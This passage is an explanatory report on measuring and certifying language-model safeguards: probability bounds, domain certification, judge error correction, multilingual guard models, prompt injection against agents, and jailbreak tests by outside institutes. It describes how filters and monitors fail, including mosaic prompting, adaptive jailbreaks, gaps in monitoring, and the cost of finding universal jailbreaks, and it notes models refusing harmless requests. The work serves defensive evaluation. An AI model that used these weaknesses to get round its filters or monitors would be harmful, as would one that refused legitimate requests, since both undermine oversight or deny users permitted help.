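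Estimating a very small elicitation probability by plain sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, made by steering its hidden states, and then correcting for the difference between the two versions. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each of these answers is 20,000 times as probable under it as under the original model. The original model's rate is then 0.2/20,000, or one in 100,000. A few dozen samples from the unsafe version could be enough to estimate this rate, whereas plain sampling would need 100,000 answers on average to find one harmful one. However, the estimate can be far too low if the original model gives kinds of harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely produces. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models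 with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator for single rare events and suggests using its results in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

### Searching the most probable answers first

BEAVER, the program that Wadhwa and colleagues developed, does not sample at all. It uses the model's token probabilities to compute a lower and an upper bound on a prompt's success probability, and both bounds are certain, given the checker. The program builds a tree in which each branch adds a token:

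1. It starts with an empty answer, which has probability 1 and is "open", meaning that the program does not yet know how it will turn out.
2. It picks the most probable open item in the tree.
3. If the item is a partial answer, it runs the model once and adds a branch for each possible next token. If the item is a complete answer, it runs the checker.
4. It updates the bounds. The lower bound is the total probability of the complete answers that satisfy the constraint. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that violate it.
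5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every open item is less probable than a chosen tolerance, or until it has used up its budget of model runs.

Suppose someone asks a model where Anna lives, and the answer must not name her town, Leeds.

| Step | Item | Probability | Result | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty answer | 1.00 | Branches: "Sorry" 0.60, "Leeds" 0.26, "In" 0.14 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" | 0.60 | Branches: end of answer 0.55, comma 0.05 | 0 to 1 |
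| 3 | "Sorry", complete | 0.55 | Satisfies the constraint | 0.55 to 1 |
| 4 | "Leeds" | 0.26 | Branches: end of answer 0.15, comma 0.11 | 0.55 to 1 |
| 5 | "Leeds", complete | 0.15 | Violates the constraint | 0.55 to 0.85 |

After five steps and three runs of the model, 0.55 of the probability belongs to answers that satisfy the constraint, 0.15 belongs to answers that violate it, and 0.30 is still undetermined. The true probability of satisfying the constraint must therefore lie between 0.55, if all the undetermined answers violate it, and 0.85, if they all satisfy it.

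The bounds are valid after every step, so the program can stop at any time. Adding branches doesn't change them, because the branches' probabilities add up to the probability of the item they extend. Checking a complete answer either raises the lower bound or lowers the upper bound.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if its success probability is below 0.9. The program can certify a prompt as risky once the upper bound falls below 0.9, which happens here at step 5. It certifies a prompt as safe once the lower bound reaches 0.9, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

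In this example, the program could have finished sooner. Every continuation of "Leeds" names the town, so the program could have counted the whole 0.26 as a violation after the first run of the model, which would have reduced the upper bound to 0.74. BEAVER uses this shortcut for toxicity and insecure code.

Extending the most probable partial answer first provably reaches a given tolerance fastest, because any method has to extend every partial answer whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and this order extends no others. To save memory, BEAVER also discards very improbable tokens. It adds their probability to the upper bound, as though they all led to good answers, so the bounds remain valid.

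### What BEAVER found in five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined an ordinary test request with an adversarial context, a set of instructions that pressured the model to comply.

BEAVER's verdict on each prompt is certain, but the 300 prompts are a random sample from a larger collection. The table therefore gives the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole collection that is risky.

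| Model | Leaked email addresses | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 29.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 34.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 45.9% | 89.5% |

For every model, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in the privacy task were risky, meaning that the model had more than a 10% chance of writing an address from the leaked Enron emails. The models may have guessed some of these addresses by following a pattern, because each prompt included five addresses from the same email domain. Safety on one task was also a poor guide to safety on another. For example, Qwen3-4B had the lowest rate for toxicity, but not for insecure code.

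The comparison method also produced guaranteed bounds, but it did so by drawing answers at random and adding up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Across the five models, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as the comparison method on the toxicity task, but only 1.2 times as often on the insecure code task. On the privacy task, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts, but the comparison method needed 13 times as many model runs.

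Ordinary sampling could also have flagged these prompts, despite the factor of 7.6, by counting violations instead of adding up the probabilities of toxic answers. Toxic answers vary so much that each one has a tiny probability, so adding up a few dozen of them proves little. Gemma-3-12B violated the toxicity constraint at least 68% of the time on average, so 20 samples would typically contain about 14 violations. A prompt with a violation rate of 10% would produce that many or more less than once in a billion tests. Twenty answers of 32 tokens take 640 model runs, close to the 595 that BEAVER used on average. For prompts that fail this often, BEAVER's main benefit is a verdict without any statistical uncertainty.

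### Short answers only

The method works only if complete answers are probable enough to find. Wadhwa and colleagues limited answers to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, and counted an answer as complete when it reached the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover harm that would appear after that limit.

Much longer answers would be hard to verify this way. If every token had a probability of 0.9, which is high for ordinary prose, a 66-token answer would have a total probability below 0.001, the tolerance in the toxicity tests, so the program would stop before completing it. Even when answers are short, a prompt can remain undecided if the possible answers vary too much, as happened with many of the refusals in the reasoning tests described earlier.

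The main results also apply only to sampling at temperature 1. Switching Qwen3-4B to greedy decoding reduced the number of prompts certified as risky from 103 to 85 for insecure code and from 52 to 31 for toxicity. A developer would have to run the verification with the settings the product uses.

BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model that returns only text. It tests the model without external safeguards, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them. The rates in the table are therefore weak evidence about a product in which a streaming monitor checks the same model's answers.

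### A limit that holds for every prompt

BEAVER certifies one prompt at a time, so its guarantees don't cover new prompts that an attacker might write. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove a limit that holds for every possible prompt. It applies to models with a narrow purpose, such as a medical chatbot that should not help with tax fraud.

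Their method, VALID, adds a second, much smaller language model, the guide, which learns only from texts on the permitted subject. For each request, the program does the following:

1. The large model writes a complete answer.
2. The program computes how probable this answer is under the large model, given the prompt, and under the guide, which never sees the prompt.
3. If the large model's probability is at most $2^{kN}$ times the guide's, where $N$ is the number of tokens and $k$ sets the strictness, the user gets the answer.
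4. Otherwise the program tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then declines to answer.

For any prompt $x$ and any answer $y$, the probability that the user receives $y$ is then at most

$$2^{kN}\;T\;G(y),$$

where $G(y)$ is the guide's probability for the answer. The proof is short. An answer can pass only if the large model's probability for it is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, and $T$ tries can multiply the chance of receiving it by at most $T$. The prompt does not appear in the limit, so no wording of it can raise the limit.

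The table shows two ten-token answers, with $k=5$ and a single try. The test then allows a ratio of at most $2^5$, or 32, per token.

| | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guide's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Ratio per token | 2 | 100 |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |
| Limit for any prompt | None (above 1) | About $10^{-15}$ |

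The off-topic answer could pass the test with a different prompt, but only if that prompt made the answer so improbable that the large model would almost never write it.

The limit applies to each answer separately. If the limit is $10^{-5}$ and there are 100,000 ways to word the same off-topic advice, their limits add up to 1, which rules out nothing. Emde and colleagues note that summing over all forbidden answers is intractable. Instead, they report the highest limit in a finite test set of off-topic answers. An off-topic answer outside that set may have a higher limit.

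One study tested a medical system that combined Llama-3-8B with a guide model of 184 million parameters. Lowering the limit on the probability of producing each off-topic test answer to $10^{-5}$ made the system reject 15% of good medical answers. The study also used PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, and counted a question as correct only if Llama-3-8B chose the right option and the system accepted the reference answer. The score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with the limit at $10^{-5}$, and to 47.7% at $10^{-10}$.

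Because the guide doesn't receive the question as input, it can't be used to check whether an answer fits. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. The small guide also often fails to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. The method can therefore stop a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but it offers little protection against the chatbot recommending a dangerous dose, since the right and wrong doses appear in similar sentences.

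### How checker errors change a reported rate

For a semantic constraint, even a certain bound is only as good as the checker. If a checker flags a share $t$ of harmful answers and a share $f$ of harmless ones, and the true share of harmful answers is $r$, the reported rate is on average

$$r\,t+(1-r)\,f.$$

Suppose a language model acting as judge flags 80% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones.

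| True harmful rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 4.95% | 5.75% |
| 10% | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 16% | 4% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| 90% | 72% | 0.5% | 72.5% |

This judge overestimates the rate of harmful answers when the true rate is below 20% and underestimates it above that. It also makes improvements look smaller. A defence that cut harmful answers from 10% to 1% would appear to cut them only by about half, from 12.5% to 5.75%.

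If researchers know both of the judge's error rates, they can recover the true rate by solving the formula for $r$:

$$r=\frac{\text{reported rate}-f}{t-f}.$$

For a reported rate of 12.5%, this gives 7.5/75, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Estimating those rates requires human labels. In one of the paper's examples, a judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. An interval narrower than ten percentage points then requires about 200 human-labelled answers, however many answers the judge labels.

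*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when a judge does little better than chance, because $t-f$ is then close to zero. If a judge flags 55% of harmful answers and 45% of harmless ones, a two-point error in the reported rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate.

A judge may report zero failures because there were none or because it couldn't detect them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge of automated customer transactions that reported no failures in one batch, and argues that such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate without independent human labels.

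### How reliable judges are on harmful text

Developers usually validate safety judges on ordinary test sets, where the judges agree well with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested them on answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. An initial judge, StrongREJECT, flagged answers as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of those. The people found only 1,437 (22%) harmful by the paper's counts, although its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.

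The researchers then compared four other judges with the human labels, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than that. The HarmBench classifier, which also supplied the attack success rates for BarrierSteer, was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct harmful requests and 58% of the time on Gemma-27B's. Agreement among the judges was not a reliable sign of accuracy, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed and were wrong.

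These figures overstate how often a judge errs in a whole test. Human labellers checked only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, which leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. For the same reason, the study can't measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. The Best-of-N attack can draw up to 10,000 answers per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce a false success. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

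Judges also miss harm. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered answers to deceive the judges, some judges rated every harmful answer as safe. Judges are also better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

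This makes it risky to reuse a judge's error rates from one test in another. Steering and other defences change how a model writes, so the same judge may make different errors before and after. Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, most of Perspective's high scores were false alarms. The correction formula still works if harmful answers become rarer or more common, but fails if the judge's error rates change. Researchers would therefore need new human labels for each defence and each kind of attack.

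Those labels have to include answers the judge passed. Suppose a judge flags one answer in 1,000, and people check 300 of the unflagged answers and find no harm. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of the unflagged answers could be harmful, which is ten times the share the judge flagged.

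## How constraints hold under hostile and unusual prompts

A safeguard's measured failure rate applies to prompts like those in the test, but real prompts can differ from them. Some are unusual by accident, for instance because a user writes in Welsh or pastes in a long computer program, and for these it matters how often the safeguard fails the people who write them. Hostile prompts differ on purpose, because someone has looked for wording that makes the safeguard fail, so the worst case matters more than the average.

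An accidental weakness can also help an attacker. Suppose a guard model misses 5% of harmful text in English and 30% in a language that makes up 2% of traffic. Its overall miss rate is 5.5%, close to the English rate, but an attacker who switches to the second language faces a 30% miss rate.

### Other languages

How well a guard model works outside English depends heavily on its training data. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2, a guard trained on English examples, with one built on the same underlying model but trained on several languages. Averaged across languages, the English-trained guard had an F1 score of 64.22 and the multilingual one 81.69. The table compares the final version of CultureGuard with four other guards on the same test set.

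| Guard model | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard, final version | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 84.9 | 80.4 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 71.8 | 60.5 |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 67.5 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2 | 63.9 | 79.0 |

The test set comes from CultureGuard's developers, so it may favour their guard. But PolyGuard-Qwen, a multilingual guard from another group, nearly matched CultureGuard on prompts. Llama-Guard-4-12B did worse than the older, smaller Llama-Guard-3-8B on both prompts and answers, so a newer, larger model does not necessarily do better.

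High scores in English can be misleading. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every family of guard models scored highest on the English baseline, where the best two reached 98.56 and 97.26. The paper calls such results a "deceptive ceiling" because they do not carry over to languages with little training data.

An F1 score also doesn't show which kind of error a guard makes. Suppose half the texts in a test are harmful. A guard that flags every text catches all the harmful ones, but half its flags are false alarms. Another guard raises no false alarms but misses half the harmful texts. Both have an F1 score of 66.7, although the first would make a product unusable in that language.

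*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports missed harm and over-refusal separately for each language. Its smallest guard, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an overall F1 score of 86.1 on multilingual text. *BabelSafe* (2026) also reports the two errors separately when comparing multilingual guards. It highlights the lowest false-alarm rates only among guards that catch at least half of the harmful texts.

The chat models show a less consistent pattern than the guards. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in 10 languages from 61 configurations of closed models, and 22 of the 61 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), where human annotators made the final judgments, safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than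 in English. The gap depended on the type of harm. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against intellectual property violations.

The results may be mixed partly because an attack success rate combines several effects. In a language it handles poorly, a model may be less likely to detect a harmful request, which raises the rate, but also less able to give a useful harmful answer, which lowers it. Weaker detection is the main effect on a guard model.

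Averages for a whole language can also hide a problem with one dialect, such as the one with African-American English described earlier.

### Long conversations

Most safety benchmarks test a single request and answer. In a long conversation, each message may look harmless even though together they reveal that the user plans to hurt someone. To detect the plan, a model has to combine hints from several messages, which a monitor that checks one message at a time cannot do.

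Anthropic tests its models on single requests and whole conversations. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 usually gave harmless responses to single harmful requests and that its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of recent models. In longer conversations, the model behaved about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but when a user asked how to make a dangerous activity less risky, its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic also reported that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation than previous models did.

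Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website than through its programming interface without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The website's system prompt contains safety instructions, so results measured there may overstate how well the same model handles harmful requests in another company's product.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a program simulates a user in distress over many messages. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. Like a monitor's error rate on single tokens, this per-message rate is a poor guide to whole conversations. If 99% of messages comply and the failures are independent, a conversation with 30 replies has a 26% chance of containing at least one violation.

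### Code and tools

When a model writes code or operates other software, much of its input comes from files and web pages that the user did not write. Someone else may have hidden instructions in them, an attack known as prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, tried 1,810 such attacks on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, in coding, tool-use and computer-use tasks. An attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

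The results are better in OpenAI's own test, where Astra resisted 99.79% of the injected instructions and Sol 96.23%. Part of the difference is that OpenAI counts single attempts, while Gray Swan counts a scenario as lost if any of 15 attempts works. If Astra failed independently on 0.21% of attempts, at least one of 15 would succeed 3.1% of the time. That is lower than Gray Swan's figure, so its attacks were probably also harder.

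Some safeguards may also be unavailable when software reads the output. For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for actions the user did not ask for and can pause the conversation. But one of its programming interfaces does not have this monitor. In another, some requests arrive with nothing linking them to earlier ones, so the monitor can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

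Code that runs correctly can still break a safety constraint, as the insecure code in BEAVER's tests did.

### Sensitive but harmless requests

A biology student and someone planning an attack may ask similar questions about a virus. The table compares how Sol and Astra handled such requests in two sets of tests. OpenAI tested each model alone, while SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested each with additional safeguards.

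| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: unsafe answers to severe requests | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI: unsafe answers to requests with both good and harmful uses | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests refused | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| SecureBio: harmful requests not refused | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |

In both tests, Astra missed less harm than Sol but refused more harmless requests, almost five times as many in SecureBio's test.

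SecureBio also found far more missed harm than OpenAI did, even though it tested a better-protected system. The two used different requests and different criteria. SecureBio counts every substantive answer to a request it had marked for refusal as missed harm, and it noted in its earlier test of Sol that such answers vary a lot in how dangerous they are. The true rate of dangerous answers could therefore be well below 17.1%. But a developer's own test covers only the kinds of request the developer thought of, so an outside test is a useful check.

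In cybersecurity, it is easier to see how safeguards hinder legitimate users. Defenders sometimes need to write a small program that exploits a flaw, to prove that the flaw is real and needs fixing. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for users whom OpenAI has vetted. Whether the model helps depends mostly on who is asking, because defenders and attackers word their requests in much the same way.

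### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

Attacks adapted to a particular defence succeed far more often than attacks from fixed test sets. In an extreme case, BarrierSteer on Gemma, fixed attacks succeeded 0% of the time and an adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time.

OpenAI's system card includes both kinds of test. For the fixed test, automated attackers generated prompts intended to make GPT models give harmful help. The table shows how often each model refused when tested without the classifiers that OpenAI adds in its products.

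| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

The very large measured improvement from Sol to Astra is partly due to how OpenAI built the test. The attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Prompts designed to defeat Astra would lower its rate. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist automated attackers. Half of the test prompts came from an attacker that had helped generate the training data, and half came from one that had not. Including the second attacker makes the test a better measure of how well the training carries over to new attacks.

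Luna is a smaller and cheaper model in the same family. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

In the second test, the attacker converses with the model and changes tactics based on its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt, so more attempts make the test harder. Astra again did better than its predecessors. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, so this result is stronger evidence than the fixed test that Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks.

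### Independent tests of deployed systems

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the safeguards of more advanced models than most outside groups have. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks that produce answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they found one in every system they had tested.

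Finding a jailbreak now takes longer for some systems. The institute tested two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a jailbreak that worked on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier system because a publicly known technique was enough. The later one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

The comparison involves only two systems. The institute does not name them, so they may not be two generations of the same product or even come from the same developer. The comparison also covers one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that defeating the safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful material. Models with openly published weights were 15 times easier to defeat than closed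 ones.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the models in a public competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to developers' effort on them.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in dollars. It split known jailbreaks into their components, had a program recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one.

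| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cybersecurity alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |

These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from each attempt could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so "none found" does not mean none exist.

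Sol's results in this test and in OpenAI's fixed test appear to conflict. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol, but Sol refused only 5.8% of OpenAI's high-risk biology attacks. OpenAI had selected its prompts to defeat models like Sol and tested it without the product's protective classifiers. How much each of these contributed to the difference is unknown, but the contrast is a reason to evaluate the model and the deployed system separately.

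OpenAI paid four private organisations to attack Astra with its safeguards in place. Unlike ordinary users, the testers could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search, which could also read the model's hidden reasoning, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing, equivalent to running one standard graphics processor for about 23 years. This suggests that finding a jailbreak took real effort, but the search continued after the first success, so the figure does not measure the computing needed to find just one. Anthropic's bounty programmes, described earlier, provide similar evidence, since Anthropic also set the rules for those.

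Independent testing depends on access, which governments and developers can withdraw. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' newest models. The White House had reportedly asked them to wait for an American review. In October, Britain's AI minister said the institute was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list all the models (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

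### What a filter cannot do in principle

Better training data and more testing can reduce a filter's errors. Several theoretical results concern errors that would remain.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes filters that check a text's form from filters that check its meaning. It argues that filtering by meaning can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can judge every possible text correctly. One reason is that a text may contain a computer program, and no general method can work out what every program will do. A capable model also follows instructions about how to express its answer, so what the text means to the user may depend on information the filter doesn't have.

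This result applies to a filter that must judge texts of any length without error. If answers have a maximum length and harmfulness depends only on the text, a correct filter exists in principle, because every harmful answer could be listed, although the list would be far too long to compile. A practical filter can also be designed to err on one side, for example by blocking every program that it cannot analyse. It would let no harmful program through, but would block many useful ones. Undecidability therefore rules out a perfect filter for texts of any length, but does not set a minimum error rate for ordinary requests.

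The paper's second argument works even with simple texts. Suppose a constraint forbids a model from revealing where Anna lives. The model says in one answer that she lives above the only bakery in town, and gives the bakery's address in answer to a different question. Together the two answers reveal where she lives, though neither does alone. Glukhov and colleagues use the term "mosaic prompting" for deliberately combining answers in this way.

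The argument assumes that the filter judges each answer separately or cannot see everything the user has collected. A filter that reads the whole conversation could notice the bakery problem, but not if the user asked the second question from another account, asked a different company's model, or looked in a telephone directory. Blocking each piece in advance would mean refusing to tell anyone where the bakery is. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes this problem in cybersecurity, where a user can combine permitted steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". OpenAI responds in part by tracking risk by account, which catches a user who stays on one account.

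All the guarantees in the earlier sections apply to single texts, so even a method that satisfied its constraint on every answer with probability 1 would not guarantee that the answers are harmless in combination.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and colleagues, 2025) concerns filters that use much less computation than the model they protect. The paper proves that for some models, no such filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also identifies settings in which filtering the output is intractable, and finds further obstacles for filters that rewrite text instead of blocking it. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems cannot be solved quickly.

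The theorem shows only that such models exist, and it does not predict how often a real filter fails. It also assumes that the filter cannot access the model's internal workings. A probe that reads hidden states does not fit this assumption, because it uses computation that the model has already done. The theorem therefore does not rule out probes, but they may still be unsafe.

The UK institute warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that its weaker monitor does not. Developers want monitors that use little compute because they run on every request, and the theorem gives a reason to expect that some of these savings will make their systems less secure.

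Safety training usually makes harmful texts less probable without reducing their probability to zero, so the model can still generate them and a filter must catch them. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies this kind of training together with filters of limited computing power, the combination that most deployed systems use. Masking reduces probabilities to zero, but only for texts that a formal rule can identify.

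### Raising the cost of an attack

Developers mostly accept that they cannot achieve perfect protection. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and that it aims to make them slow and difficult to find. The UK institute argues that safeguards cannot keep a capability from everyone indefinitely, because what only the most advanced models can do today will become cheaper to reproduce. It says safeguards can still create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and defenders prepare before the capability is widely available.

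Making harmful answers harder to get should work best against harms that take many steps. OpenAI's safeguards for biology rest on the hypothesis that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help, so one bad answer matters less than a long series. Suppose an attacker needs ten different answers, and the system gives each one 17.1% of the time, the rate in SecureBio's test of Astra. The attacker would need about 58 requests on average, and the system would refuse about 48 of them. Each refusal would barely slow the attacker, but together they would give the developer many chances to notice the account and close it. If the system always refused some of the ten questions, the attacker would have to find a jailbreak or another source.

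There is fairly good evidence that safeguards can make attacks take more time or money. Two outside testers used different methods. The UK institute found an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours, and FAR.AI found costs ranging from $58 to more than $14,000. Both sets of results also suggest that the time or money required depends on what developers do, since systems from the same period differed so much.

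It is much less certain that a higher cost prevents harm, because none of these tests observed real attackers. Seven hours of an expert's time might stop a curious amateur, but $14,000 is a small sum for a criminal group or a state. The cost also applies mainly to whoever finds the jailbreak first. Once that person publishes it, others can use it until the developer fixes the flaw, as the 10-minute attack with a known technique shows. An attacker who cannot afford to defeat one model can also try a less protected one. In FAR.AI's test, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24 in cybersecurity, and one that worked in every field tested cost $58.

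Open-weight models also limit the delay. The UK institute's report put them four to eight months behind the best closed models, and nobody can recall or repair a model once people have downloaded it. If that gap persists and developers don't find a way to protect open weights, safeguards on closed models would keep a dangerous capability out of general reach for less than a year.
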